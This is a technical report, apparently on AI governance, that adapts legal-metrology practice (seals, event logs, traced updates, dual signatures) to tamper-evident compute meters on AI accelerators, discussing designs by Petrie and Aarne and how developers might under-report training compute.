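James Petrie's design has the smallest part to approve, a security block of fewer than 40,000 transistors that is repeated across the chip. Ten thousand of these blocks would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's transistors. Each block checks a cryptographically signed licence and holds a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip that it controls. It resembles a prepayment electricity meter. The authority would know how much computation it had licensed, but would need a further reading to learn how much of it the developer had used.

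An examiner could study one block in great detail, since its logic and public keys are fixed in the circuits and cannot be updated. The manufacturer therefore could not correct a mistake in chips already sold, or replace their public keys if an attacker stole the matching private key used to sign licences. A block responds only to activity in the circuits it controls. It has no information about the data or the other chips working on the same model, so it could not assign its count to a training run. Petrie has worked out the circuit in some detail, but Ansari found no working prototype. A manufacturer could put the blocks only into new chips.

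Adapted performance counters, the cheapest of the three, are at the opposite extreme. They can measure traffic between chips as well as operations, but firmware access makes them weak against an adversary. It also makes the approved part large, because an examiner has to include all the software that can alter the count. A signed metering block would solve both problems, but the manufacturer would have to design new hardware, which would remove much of the cost advantage.

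The remaining design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), uses a separate guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would collect information about the accelerator's work, check it against agreed rules and issue signed certificates. Petrie and Aarne argue that it could be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and that its designers could publish its full design without revealing the chipmaker's trade secrets. An examiner could therefore inspect the whole guarantee processor even if the accelerator's design remained secret.

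The guarantee processor is also meant to let governments add rules later, such as limits on where a chip may operate. If the FLOP counter shared its software with these rules, the meter's approval would have to be reviewed each time a rule was added. To avoid this, the designers would have to separate the counting module from the processor's other modules, as a fuel dispenser's manufacturer separates metering from payments.

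All three designs still need research and development. A FlexHEG prototype exists, but it measures the chip's power use from outside and does not handle the chip's data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building the full design into all leading accelerators would take 1 to 4 years, and that those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. They hope adding separate hardware to existing chips would be faster.

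### A guarantee processor between the chip and the outside world

In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the Interlock, which the guarantee processor controls. The Interlock encrypts outgoing data with keys that only approved chips receive, so the guarantee processor has a reliable record of which chips exchange data. The guarantee processor can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the examiner may not need to know how the chip works inside.

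This is convincing for the data passing between chips, but less so for the number of operations. An accelerator can do a huge amount of arithmetic on data already in its memory, and none of it passes through the Interlock, so the guarantee processor needs another source for the count. If it uses the existing counters, the firmware that reads them is still part of the measurement chain, and the approved part is much larger than the guarantee processor.

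Counting from the programs sent to the chip avoids that firmware, but the guarantee processor then has to rely on the chip to execute them as received. The number of operations may also depend on the data, as in a model that uses different parameters for different pieces of text. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations and compare the results. Repeating the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100, would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. These checks would show that the chip performed the declared operations, but a developer who wanted a low total would leave some undeclared. To find those, the guarantee processor would have to account for everything in the chip's memory. A signed metering block connected directly to the guarantee processor would be easier to examine,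 but the chipmaker would have to build it.

The Interlock could be part of the accelerator, a small chip beside it, part of its memory or a separate device on the network. Petrie and Aarne see the network card as a promising place for the Interlock, because another manufacturer's card can replace the original. Amazon, for example, uses its own cards with Nvidia's NVL72 racks. But the 72 accelerators in such a rack exchange most of their data over Nvidia's direct links, which bypass the network card. Instructions from the server's processor bypass it too. A network card could keep a reliable log for the rack as a whole, but it would need other connections to measure each chip.

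An added device also allows a fraud that a built-in meter does not: the developer could connect the guarantee processor to an idle chip and train on another. The OIML guards against swapped components by pairing them. At the raised level, the two components exchange certificates signed by the manufacturer, record the exchange in the event log and sign all later messages. If the receiving component cannot verify a signature, it prevents further measurements. To be paired this way, the accelerator would need its own secret key that an attacker could not copy to another chip.

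Ansari writes that the published literature has not addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through a guarantee processor. A year earlier, Petrie and Aarne had estimated one part of that loss, the computing power needed for encryption. They assumed that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations, and compared this with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Encrypting the 900 GB per second that Nvidia's direct links can carry would take 900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15), or about 3% of the chip's computing power.

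| Data path on an H100 | Data per second | Computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| To the server and the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |
| Direct links to other accelerators | 900 GB | 3% |
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1% to 2% in typical conditions, 5% if regulation required it and perhaps 20% with strong support from their leaders. If a percentage loss of computing power counts as the same percentage rise in cost, a regulator could reasonably demand encryption on the network and the direct links, but probably not between the accelerator and its memory. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce the cost.

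These estimates leave out delay, which may matter more. Accelerators in a large training run exchange results constantly and often have to wait for one another, so even a short delay in each exchange could slow the whole run. Most of the encryption work can be done before the data arrives, which Petrie and Aarne expect to bring the delay from encryption itself close to zero. However, the H100's existing encryption for traffic to the server does add a delay, and the Interlock would also have to read and update the FLOP logs. To measure the total slowdown, engineers would have to run the same training job with and without an Interlock, on enough chips for the delays to accumulate.

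## Seals and evidence of tampering

Separating the metering software from everything else achieves little if someone can open the case and replace that software. The traditional safeguard is a seal, which in its oldest form is a wire threaded through drilled screws and closed with a crimped piece of lead. Anyone with pliers can cut the wire but can't easily restore it, so the next inspector will know that somebody may have changed the meter.

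OIML guidance requires seals to make an intervention "impossible or evident". WELMEC uses "prevention" only for means that make a change impossible. Detecting tampering is often enough in trade, because the inspector knows who owns the meter and the authorities can fine the owner, but it depends on someone checking the seal.

### From lead wire to secure boot

Until 1979 the United States accepted only lead-and-wire seals, according to training slides from NIST (2019). It then began to allow adhesive seals, and added electronic records of changes in 1989. A physical seal has to show who applied it, or a dishonest owner could cut it off and fit a new one. Wisconsin DATCP's *Security Sealing of Devices* (2017), a state policy for inspectors, requires every seal to carry one identifier for the service company and another for the technician.

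Electronic meters need seals for their memory as well as their screws. The manufacturer can seal the housing that contains the memory chip, or seal the chip to its circuit board. In another OIML design, the memory accepts new data only when a switch is in the right position, and a technician has to break a seal to move the switch. The circuit must prevent anyone from bypassing the switch by bridging its contacts.

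An event counter reveals tampering without a physical barrier. It rises by one whenever someone changes a legally relevant parameter, and nobody can reset it. The starting value is marked durably on the instrument. If the marked value is 4 and the display shows 6, someone has made two changes since the marking, and the meter counts as unverified, as if someone had cut a seal wire. The OIML accepts this design at the normal risk level.

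One of its examples at the raised level restricts access to authorised people. A technician uses a smart card with a personal identification number. The meter checks the card's cryptographic certificate and records in the event log whose card it was and what changed, as an electronic counterpart to the technician's mark on a lead seal.

Checksums can reveal a change to the program. At each start-up, the meter calculates a checksum of its program and parameters, compares it with a stored value and stops if the two differ. A meter that runs continuously repeats the check on a timer. At the raised level, the OIML's example uses a cryptographic hash, which makes it impractical to write a different program with the same hash.

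A program's check of itself is weak evidence that it hasn't been altered, because a dishonest replacement could display the expected number. Secure boot starts the checks in hardware instead. A trusted platform module, a small security chip, checks the signature of the boot loader. The boot loader then checks the operating system, which checks the metering program before starting it. Each step detects changes in the next, but the chain depends on the first step and runs only at start-up. AI chips may run for weeks without restarting, so a compute meter would also need periodic checks.

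### The three US categories

The general rules in NIST's *Handbook 44* (2026) require manufacturers to give each device either a seal that someone has to break before making a harmful change or another approved form of security, such as an event log. Since 2016 the handbook has also treated any update to metrologically significant software as a "sealable event".

Sealing every setting would make a device unusable, so type examiners have criteria for deciding which settings need a seal. They consider how easily a setting could be used for fraud and how likely the fraud is to go unnoticed. According to NIST, a filling station can change its prices without breaking a seal because it does so routinely. A setting also needs no seal if the wrong choice would cause an obvious error, or if changing it takes a physical act such as cutting a wire on the circuit board. On a fuel dispenser, the calibration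 factor and the octane blend need seals, but the display resolution does not.

By the same criteria, a compute meter's table of operations per instruction would need a seal, because a small reduction in its values would be hard to notice. The interval between reports would probably not need one.

The type of seal depends on how someone can reach the settings. NIST's *Handbook 44* (2025) divides fuel dispensers into three categories. The last column of the table lists a compute meter that might fit each.

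| Category | Access to settings | Required seal | Possible compute meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only at the device | Physical seal, or two event counters | Settings that a technician can change only on the circuit board |
| 2 | Remote, but controlled by hardware on site | Physical seal on that hardware, or two event counters | Remote settings that work only after someone moves a switch in the server |
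| 3 | Remote, unrestricted or behind a password | Event log in the device | Firmware settings that an administrator can change over the network |

One of the two event counters is for calibration parameters, which technicians expect to adjust, and the other is for configuration parameters, which they normally set once at installation. A category 2 or 3 dispenser must either clearly indicate that it is in remote configuration mode or not operate in that mode.

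A category 3 device may have no physical seal, so its log has to contain more than a count of changes. In an example NIST gives trainees, somebody sets a dispenser on the evening of 24 December to treat 994 pulses from its flow sensor as a gallon, and on 29 December somebody sets it to 1,040. If 1,040 is correct, customers over Christmas received 4.4% less fuel than they paid for. The log contains similar changes around most weekends and holidays, whereas a broken wire seal would have shown only that someone had opened the dispenser.

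A changed counter or a suspicious log does not establish fraud, because an honest repair leaves the same kind of record. Williams (2003), in *Inspecting Equipment with Audit Trails*, tells inspectors to compare the current values with earlier ones and then consider test results, complaints and the history of the business. Measurement Canada's *Field Inspection Manual* tells scale inspectors to record event counter values for future reference. Someone therefore has to keep the earlier values where the device's owner can't alter them.

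Today's chip counters would belong in category 3, because an administrator can reach them through firmware. Category 2 would require someone to visit 1,250 servers whenever a cluster of 10,000 chips needed a new setting, which is tolerable only if changes are rare. Category 1 may be realistic for the table of operations per instruction. The chip's circuits determine how many multiplications an instruction performs, so the table should need to change after manufacture only if it contains a mistake. The designer could therefore build the table into the silicon.

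If a compute meter did use event counters, they would need more digits than the three in US counters. A three-digit counter that rolled over would return to its starting value after 1,000 changes. Making that many changes by hand at a dispenser's keypad would take a long time, but a program could make them quickly.

### After a seal is broken

A meter with a broken seal may still be accurate, but it loses its legal status. Under the OIML guidance, if a verified update breaks a seal, the meter should not be used for legal purposes until it has passed a new verification and its seals have been renewed. Similarly, if a stored or transmitted reading fails its integrity check, the receiving software may have to discard it or mark it unusable.

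Whether the meter should also stop measuring depends on whether the activity it measures would continue without it. The OIML calls a fuel dispenser's measurement interruptible because the pump stops when the meter does, so no fuel goes unmeasured.

A heat meter, which measures the heat a building draws from a hot-water network, has to keep running, as an electricity meter does. If it stopped, the water would keep flowing, and a dishonest customer could get free heating by triggering the tamper alarm. In the OIML's example, the meter therefore displays an error and records when it occurred.

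A compute meter is more like the heat meter, because the chip can keep computing after its counter has stopped, and the uncounted operations benefit the developer. But a chip is much easier to interrupt than a building's heating, because training programs regularly save their progress and can resume from the last save. A designer could therefore make the chip halt whenever its meter stops, as a fuel dispenser does.

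False alarms make halting disruptive. If each chip's tamper sensor gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day, and each could pause the whole training run. Petrie and Aarne include a low rate of false alarms among the design goals for their guarantee processor.

A better rule might let the chip continue but count the doubtful period at the highest rate the chip could have achieved. At its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 1.7 × 10^20 operations in a day. Adding that amount for one faulty chip would hardly affect a total near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If all 10,000 chips lost their seals for a day, the addition would be 1.7 × 10^24, or 17% of the threshold. This would give the developer a good reason to keep the seals intact and report faults quickly. The rule would be harsh on the developer if a faulty update from the manufacturer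 had caused the problem, so the law would need an exception for such cases.

### Two cases of tampering

In October 1998, the Los Angeles district attorney charged four men with fraud over computer chips that made fuel dispensers overstate how much petrol customers had received. The problem came to light when motorists complained that they had paid for more petrol than their tanks could hold. Inspectors initially found it hard to prove because the dispensers were accurate at 5 and 10 gallons, the amounts inspectors normally tested.

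An ordinary accuracy test provides only weak evidence about tampering by someone who knows what the test will be. A developer could program a compute meter to read accurately on an examiner's reference workloads and under-report everything else. Evidence about the inside of the device, such as an intact seal or a matching checksum, doesn't depend on which workload the inspector chooses. The 2016 rule on software updates now covers part of this problem in the United States, although a log can record only changes made through the approved update process.

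The other case involved electricity meters in Puerto Rico, where a utility asked the FBI in 2009 to investigate widespread power theft. The FBI described its findings in a May 2010 bulletin, which the journalist Brian Krebs reported on in 2012. The FBI believed that former employees of the meter manufacturer and employees of the utility had been changing the meters' settings for cash, charging $300 to $1,000 for a home and about $3,000 for a business. An altered meter typically cut the bill by 50% to 75%. The FBI estimated that the utility's losses could reach $400 million a year.

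The tampering left these meters physically intact because it used a connection intended for maintenance. The meters kept sending plausible readings to the utility, which no longer needed to send anyone to look at them. A spot check eventually found that about 10% of the meters checked had been altered.

A seal on the housing could not have revealed this tampering. Under the OIML guidance, a meter should protect its parameters against changes through every interface, for example by accepting a calibration command only when a sealed switch allows it. The maintenance and debugging connections on an AI chip need the same protection, because they could be used to bypass an otherwise well-sealed meter. The case also suggests that seals need to protect against insiders, since the chipmaker's engineers would know the maintenance commands and a developer could offer them far more than $3,000.

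### What could seal a chip

The chip's own package is the closest thing to a sealed housing. If the counting circuit is part of the accelerator, anyone altering its signals has to work inside the silicon, which Petrie and Aarne consider much harder than tampering with connections between components. But an ordinary package is not designed as a seal. It carries no technician's mark, and an inspector may not be able to tell whether a laboratory has opened and closed it.

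Manufacturers could add a tamper-evident enclosure, but they would have to decide how much to put inside it. A seal around the whole server would be cheap, but technicians open servers to replace failed parts, so broken seals would soon become routine and tell inspectors little. A seal around the accelerator alone would survive most repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest that protecting just the chip could leave fewer places to attack, although a larger enclosure might still be needed to keep tools away from the chip's surface. The enclosure must also work with air or liquid cooling, since an H100 gives off up to 700 watts of heat.

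One-way fuses, microscopic links in the chip that a current can permanently change, are the nearest equivalent of an event counter. If the chip blew one fuse at each legally relevant change, no software could reset the count, but a row of 64 fuses would run out after 64 changes. Fuses can also store the lowest firmware version the chip will accept. This rollback protection would prevent a developer from reinstalling an old, properly signed version with a known flaw.

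AI chips already use fuses to hold secret keys. Ansari describes how the H100's security starts from keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. These keys support secure boot and attestation, in which the chip sends a cryptographically signed statement about its identity and software. An inspector can use this statement to confirm that the approved firmware is running without entering the building.

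A secret key can serve as a seal. If sensors in the enclosure detect an intrusion, the chip can erase the key, after which it can no longer sign its readings. The missing signature is evidence of tampering, just as a cut seal wire is. The FlexHEG design adds a more drastic response, blowing fuses to disable the chip permanently.

Ansari considers the H100's attestation better suited to tasks on a single chip than to a full training run. That matters less for metering than for most other uses, because each chip would only have to attest to its own counter. A more serious limitation is that attestation identifies the firmware but does not show whether someone has altered the circuits. Researchers have also defeated some deployed attestation schemes. An inspector should therefore treat a valid attestation as one piece of evidence, alongside the condition of the enclosure and the plausibility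 of the reading.

Chip seals are also harder to replace than lead wire. After a legitimate repair, a technician can fit a new wire in a minute. Nobody can restore a blown fuse, and a chip that has erased its key needs a new key from a trusted party, who must first check that the chip is still genuine. Unless the manufacturer provides a way to reseal the chip, every false alarm could mean replacing an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

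### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

For claims about past computation, Petrie and Aarne agree with Ansari that tampering need only leave evidence, but they think promises about future use need more. The requirements differ because the seal has to stop different kinds of cheat. The risk of discovery deters a covert cheat, who wants to keep appearing compliant, but not an overt one, such as a government abandoning a treaty. To stop an overt cheat, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could get past its controls.

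A developer that has to report its training compute under the EU or Californian rules would cheat only in secret, if at all, because it has to keep doing business under the same authorities. Tamper evidence is therefore the right standard for these laws. It also means that a false alarm leads to an inspection rather than a disabled chip. Under a cap on training, the evidence might come too late, because the developer could finish the model before anyone checked the seals.

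An inspector also does not have to examine every chip to find evidence of tampering. If a developer has disabled the counters on 500 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 60 chips at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 500. The developer would face those odds at every inspection.

This calculation assumes that inspectors can always recognise an altered chip. Before relying on the calculation, an approval body would have to give sealed accelerators to a capable laboratory, have it open and reseal some of them, and see whether inspectors could tell which ones had been opened.

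## Event logs and software updates

A broken seal shows that somebody may have changed a meter, but many changes are legitimate. Manufacturers correct software faults, and a utility may need to send the same correction to a million meters. If each correction broke a seal, a technician would have to visit every meter. An event log avoids these visits by recording each change in the meter itself. The meter can then keep its legal status after an approved change, and an inspector can still find an unapproved one.

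### What the log records

The OIML calls the log an audit trail. Its events are changes to legally relevant parameters, updates to legally relevant software, and any other legally relevant activity that may influence the measurement. Failures go into a separate error log. WELMEC defines an event more broadly, as an action that affects the integrity, authenticity or availability of a protected asset. Deleting stored readings would clearly qualify, even though it changes neither the settings nor the program.

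WELMEC's 2026 software guide has two requirements for logs, R2 and R3. R2 applies whenever a meter's protection relies on leaving evidence of a change. The evidence must contain enough information, be comprehensible and last for a reasonable period, which examiners take to be at least the longest expected time between two inspections or verifications. The meter must also check itself periodically. If it finds a change the rules do not allow, it must invalidate its inscriptions, switch off its indications, and either mark its results as invalid or provide evidence that they are.

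R3 covers permitted changes that need no new verification, and sets the minimum that each entry must contain. The table compares this minimum with the OIML's and with the US rule for scales that people can adjust remotely, as reproduced in ISWM's *Handbook 44 General and Scale Code For Scale Technicians* (2025), a guide from a weighing-industry association. The US rule lists contents only for parameter entries.

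| Content of an entry | OIML | WELMEC, R3 | US rule for scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the change | yes | yes | yes |
| Parameter: which one | yes | yes | yes |
| Parameter: old value | yes | no | no |
| Parameter: new value | yes | no | yes |
| Software: versions before and after | yes | yes | – |
| Software: source of the update | if available | if available | – |
| Software: success or failure | yes | no | – |

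WELMEC's minimum entry for a parameter change does not include the old or new value, although the rules for a category of instrument may add to it. The minimum entry shows that somebody changed the calibration factor on 3 May, but not whether the change was 0.01% or 10%. The US entry gives only the new value, so an inspector has to look for the old one in an earlier entry, which the meter may have deleted. A compute meter should record both values. If a developer lowered the number of operations per instruction for a month and then restored it, the authority could use the two values to estimate how much computation was missing.

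### Protecting the log and its clock

The log is legally relevant software, so nobody may delete or improperly alter its entries. The OIML forbids software updates from erasing, overwriting or exchanging the log, because a fraudulent version could otherwise remove the record of its own installation. In one of the OIML's examples, the module that maintains the log is never updated, so that a new version cannot weaken it. WELMEC's ready-made design has a module that checks the log regularly and disables measurement if someone has altered it.

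A chip designer could link the log's entries in a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to recalculate every later one. The chain would not reveal that someone had deleted the most recent entries, so the authority would need to receive the latest hash from time to time.

The log also needs a clock that the owner can't adjust unnoticed. A developer who set the clock forward by a month could install undercounting firmware in May and have the log date it to June, after the training run had ended. Under the OIML guidance, time stamps come from a clock inside the meter. The meter may set that clock automatically only from legal time (the country's official time) received in an authenticated way. The OIML's example for the raised risk level adds a timer driven by a separate quartz crystal. The meter compares the timer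 with the clock, for instance once a day, and reacts if they differ too much.

WELMEC also accepts a timer that counts in only one direction, as long as the certificate explains how to convert its value into elapsed time. Such a timer would be easier to build into a chip than a full clock. An ordinary quartz crystal is off by perhaps 20 parts per million, or about 10 minutes a year, which is accurate enough to date firmware updates. But a timer without a battery stops when the server loses power, and then the log shows the order of events but not their dates.

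The chip could fetch the time whenever it starts, but servers usually get their time from another computer on the network, and the developer may control that computer. A time server run by the authority could sign each answer together with a random number that the chip just sent, so that nobody could replay an old answer. The developer could still delay a genuine answer, so the chip should reject answers that take too long.

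### When the log is full

The OIML requires the log to have enough space to trace all updates between at least two successive verifications or inspections. If the log still fills up, the meter may delete the oldest entry or block further changes, depending on which option the committee for that category of instrument chooses. A meter that blocks changes allows no software updates, and it allows parameter changes only if someone breaks a seal. WELMEC's ready-made design is stricter, because a full log usually stops the measurement.

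According to ISWM, US practice requires the log to hold ten records for each parameter that needs a seal, up to 1,000 in total. A scale with 20 such parameters needs room for 200 records, and one with 150 needs room for 1,000. The limit applies to the whole log, so a technician who repeatedly adjusts one setting can use up the space for the others.

Deleting the oldest entry is risky in a device that accepts commands from programs. A script that changed a harmless setting 1,000 times could remove the evidence of a fraudulent change from the log, or return a three-digit event counter to its starting value. The OIML excludes redundant entries from the stored total, but this helps only if the meter can identify them.

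Refusing further changes once the event log is full protects the evidence, but it also lets anyone who fills the log block a security update. A chip could reserve separate log space for software updates, so that parameter changes could not use it up. It should also keep measuring when the log is full, or the developer could run uncounted operations by filling the log.

### A traced update, step by step

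A traced update is a software change that the meter logs and that needs no new verification. It is available only for versions that conform to the approved type and appear in the certificate, so an examiner must have accepted the new version beforehand. Suppose a manufacturer wants to replace version 4.1 of a household meter's software with version 4.2. Under the OIML guidance, the update proceeds as follows:

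1. The meter loads version 4.2 into temporary storage, while version 4.1 remains installed.
2. It calculates a checksum or hash of the new file and compares it with the expected value, which reveals any damage or alteration.
3. It checks the manufacturer's digital signature, using a public key stored in its legally relevant software. The hash alone would not be enough, because anyone who altered the file could also supply a matching hash.
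4. It installs version 4.2. If this requires switching off a protection, the meter must switch it on again immediately afterwards, even if the installation fails.
5. It logs the time, both version identifiers, the result and, if available, the source of the update.
6. It activates version 4.2.

If the integrity or authenticity check fails, the meter discards the new file. It may continue with version 4.1 or switch to an inoperable mode, in which it cannot measure and can only restart the download or show an error. The meter also logs failed attempts, so a series of badly signed files would appear in the log.

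Once started, a traced update must run automatically. National law may require the owner's consent, which the owner could give by pressing a button. Requiring consent is reasonable for a household but awkward for a compute meter, because a developer that had discovered a flaw in version 4.1 could keep it by refusing version 4.2. A law could instead let the developer choose when to install the update within two weeks, for instance when the training program had just saved its progress.

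WELMEC's version of the procedure has further safeguards. The meter does not start an update that it cannot log, limits the number of attempts in a given period, and stops measuring during the update. For water meters, installation may take at most one minute unless the manufacturer takes other measures, such as installing the software when consumption is low.

A similar limit would keep the gap in a compute meter's record very small. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10^20 operations in a minute. Twelve one-minute updates would leave about 2.8 × 10^21 operations uncounted, or 0.03% of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The limit on attempts matters more, because a developer could otherwise keep the meter from measuring by repeatedly sending it faulty updates. The simplest solution would be to pause the chip's other work while its meter updates.

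### Verified updates and calibration

After a verified update, the meter must pass a new verification before anyone uses it for legal purposes. The update breaks a physical or electronic seal, and the OIML recommends that a person be on site to check that the installation succeeded. The software may still arrive over a network.

This would be a lot of work in a data centre. If a technician needed ten minutes for each server, a cluster of 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers would take about 208 hours. Monthly updates would take 2,500 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. Routine firmware updates would therefore have to be traced updates.

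The OIML nevertheless recommends that only a verified update should change device-specific parameters, especially calibration parameters. These differ from meter to meter because they correct for small differences between sensors. If a manufacturer mistakenly sends an electricity meter a calibration factor of 1.031 instead of 1.013, the meter will read about 1.8% high, even though the file arrives intact, the signature is genuine and the log records the change correctly. Detecting the error requires comparing the meter with a reference, which a traced update does not include.

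A fault in the program affects every meter of the type in the same way. A laboratory can test the new version on a few specimens, and the signature shows that the other meters have received the same version. The OIML treats parameters that are identical in every meter of a type as part of the software, so a traced update can change them if the new version has been through the same examination.

A compute meter's table of operations per instruction would be a parameter of this kind, since a given instruction performs the same number of operations on every chip of the same design. A digital counter might need no individual calibration, so it would be suited to traced updates. A meter that inferred computation from a chip's power use would need a calibrated sensor, and any change to the sensor's calibration factor would require a new comparison with a reference.

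### How large a chip's log would be

If an AI chip stays in service for eight years, and its meter receives 12 firmware updates and 20 parameter changes a year, the log will contain 256 entries. An entry of 200 bytes has room for the time, hashes identifying the old and new software, the source, the result and a digital signature. At that size, the log would take up about 51 kilobytes, which would fit in a small memory beside the counter.

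AI chips also adjust their clock frequency constantly, and operators may change the power limit to suit the building's electricity supply. If the meter logged one such change every minute, it would add about 4.2 million entries in eight years.

| What counts as an event | Entries in eight years | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware updates and parameter changes | 256 | 51 KB | 510 MB |
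| The same, plus one summary a day | 3,178 | 640 KB | 6.4 GB |
| The same, plus a clock or power change every minute | 4.2 million | 840 MB | 8.4 TB |

A data centre could easily store 8.4 terabytes, but a small metering block could not hold 840 megabytes in its own memory. The larger log would also be much harder to use, because only about one entry in 16,000 would concern firmware or parameters. US practice never requires a meter to keep more than 1,000 records. With room for that many, a meter that made an entry every minute would overwrite its history in under 17 hours, while one that made 32 entries a year would take 31 years.

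An event log's usefulness depends on what counts as an event, and the OIML's definition is open to interpretation. If a meter counts instructions, the clock frequency is only an operating condition, like the temperature around an electricity meter, and its normal changes are not events. If the meter estimates operations from the clock frequency, as Nvidia's monitoring formula does, the current frequency is measurement data. The maximum frequency in the formula is a parameter, and any change to it should be logged.

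Clock and power readings may still help reveal tampering, because an attacker might disturb the counter with a sudden change in voltage. The meter could record readings outside the chip's rated range in the error log and ignore the rest. If the authority wanted more, a daily summary of the lowest and highest values would add only 2,922 entries over the eight years.

In May 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget replaced its 2021 logging rules for federal agencies. Security Boulevard's *Knowing What You Know* (2026) stresses that under the new memorandum agencies need logs that help them detect, analyse and respond to unusual activity quickly, not just more logs. A compute meter's log would not do this if it buried one unauthorised firmware change among millions of clock adjustments.

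If a chip did need a longer log, it could export old entries. The OIML accepts cloud storage when the meter signs its datasets and numbers them consecutively, so that a missing dataset leaves a gap in the numbering. The meter also checks that a random selection of exported datasets still exists. If it loses its connection, it stores new data locally and stops measuring when the local storage is full. The OIML wrote this example for measurement data, but it applies the same storage requirements to log files.

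An inspector must still be able to read an exported log. NCWM's *Review of Block 3 Items Category 3 Method of Sealing Paragraphs* (2026), from the council that adopts the US handbook, shows most US codes require the log to be available at the inspection or on demand through a device on site. The exceptions are the code for electric vehicle chargers and a tentative one for non-utility electricity meters. NIST's Office of Weights and Measures wants to keep that requirement's intent, so that inspectors can review the log on the spot or refer to it later.

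### Urgent security patches

In legal metrology, an examiner is supposed to see new metering software before any meter runs it. A delay of a few weeks is usually harmless for a fuel dispenser, but a data centre's networks expose it to attackers, and the US logging memorandum is based on the premise that attackers now use AI to move faster. As with drivers, a delay would force the operator to choose between running software with a known flaw and installing an unapproved fix.

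A separate metering block would avoid this choice for most patches. But the block would still need code to check signatures and answer commands, and programmers make mistakes in such code. The manufacturer would need a way to fix those mistakes quickly.

Urgent patches could receive provisional approval. The manufacturer would sign the patch, the chips would install and log it, and an examiner would review it within, say, 30 days. Each chip would sign readings immediately before and after the update. If the examiner rejected the patch, the authority would know which part of the total was in doubt and could disregard the readings for that period or replace them with a cautious estimate. The current guidance has no such route because the OIML allows only versions named in the certificate, so lawmakers or the committee for compute meters would have to create it.

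The choice of fallback also matters more for a security patch. Returning to the old version is sensible after a failed routine update, but dangerous if the update was meant to fix a vulnerability that attackers already use. A developer could also deliberately make the update fail in order to keep the old version. If the patch still fails after a short period of further attempts, the meter should switch to its inoperable mode. The chip should then stop, or the authority should count its work at the maximum rate until the patch is installed.

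### Who signs the software

The OIML expects new software to come from the certificate owner, who is generally the manufacturer. In electricity metering, the manufacturer is usually independent of both the utility and the household. Some AI developers, however, design their own chips. Google trains its models on its own processors (TPUs), so if it also designed the compute meter, it would sign the firmware that measured its own training runs.

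The OIML also mentions the option of a signature from a trustworthy institution, such as an authority that issues OIML certificates. A compute meter could require both this signature and the manufacturer's. The manufacturer's signature would show where the software came from, and the institution's would show that an examiner had accepted it. An attacker who stole one of the two private keys could not install software with that key alone.

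Requiring two signatures slows urgent patches, because the institution would have to be available at any hour to sign them. It could keep a separate key for provisional approvals, which would expire after 30 days unless the examiner confirmed them. The chip would need a reliable clock to enforce the expiry date. If an independent manufacturer made the chip, its signature alone might be enough during those 30 days. A developer that made its own chips should need the second signature from the start.

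### What a compute log reveals

Detailed records of an AI chip's work would contain commercial secrets. A sudden rise in activity on 10,000 chips would show when a training run began, and a simultaneous drop would show that it had ended or crashed. A competitor could also work out how many chips the run used, how efficiently they worked and roughly when the model might be ready. Counts for each number format would show which low-precision methods the developer had adopted. In a cloud company's data centre, some of these secrets would belong to its customers.

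Even the short event log is sensitive because it lists firmware versions, which an attacker could use to find chips that still have a known flaw.

Existing metering rules do little to keep a meter's data confidential. WELMEC requires confidentiality only for secrets such as cryptographic keys, which a meter needs to protect its other assets, and not for readings or logs. A law on compute meters would have to add its own rules on who may see the data, how long they may keep it and what they may use it for.

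The scheme could also limit the data that leaves the building, an approach known as data minimisation. For a threshold on training compute, the authority needs only the total for a model and evidence that the meters were working properly. Each of 10,000 chips could release two signed readings, one at the start of a training run and one at the end. An auditor could check the 20,000 signatures and pass on a single total. The authority would also receive the event logs, which reveal little about the training at 32 entries a year.

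The authority cannot investigate a suspicious result from a total alone, so the detailed records should still exist somewhere. OIML guidance on meters that contain a neural network offers a precedent. The meter logs a hash of the network's parameters whenever they change. The full parameter file may stay outside the meter if it is too large, but it must be accessible on request.

A compute meter could do the same with its minute-by-minute record. At the end of each day it would calculate a hash of the record, log the hash and send it to the authority, while the developer kept the record itself. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the day's work, especially if the meter added a random number to the record to prevent guessing. If a question arose later, an inspector could ask for one day's record and check it against the hash, which would not match if the developer had altered the record.

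The developer could still claim to have lost the record, so the law would need to set a retention period and a consequence for missing records, such as assuming the chips ran at their maximum rate that day, as after a broken seal.

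## Examining the design before approval

A new type of meter has no legal status until a notified body has examined it, even if the manufacturer has declared an accuracy class, fitted seals and built in an event log. The European Union lets manufacturers of gas and electricity meters choose between type examination (module B) followed by checks on production, and full quality assurance with design examination (module H1).

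### Two routes to a certificate

Under module B, the manufacturer applies to a single notified body and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another. This stops the manufacturer from applying to several at once and using the most lenient decision. The notified body then decides whether to examine a complete specimen, the documents plus specimens of critical parts, or the documents alone. It checks that any specimens match the documents, runs tests or has a laboratory run them, and writes an evaluation report. If it refuses a certificate, the European Union requires it to give detailed reasons.

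Under module H1, the manufacturer runs an approved quality system that covers design, production and final testing. The notified body still examines the design, but it works from documents and from test results that the manufacturer's own laboratory may have produced. It also audits the manufacturer periodically and may visit without warning.

A chipmaker would probably prefer H1, because chipmakers have better equipment for testing their chips than any notified body has. Lawmakers could reasonably refuse this route to an AI developer that designs its own chips, since the company testing the meter would also benefit from a low reading.

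### What the manufacturer hands over

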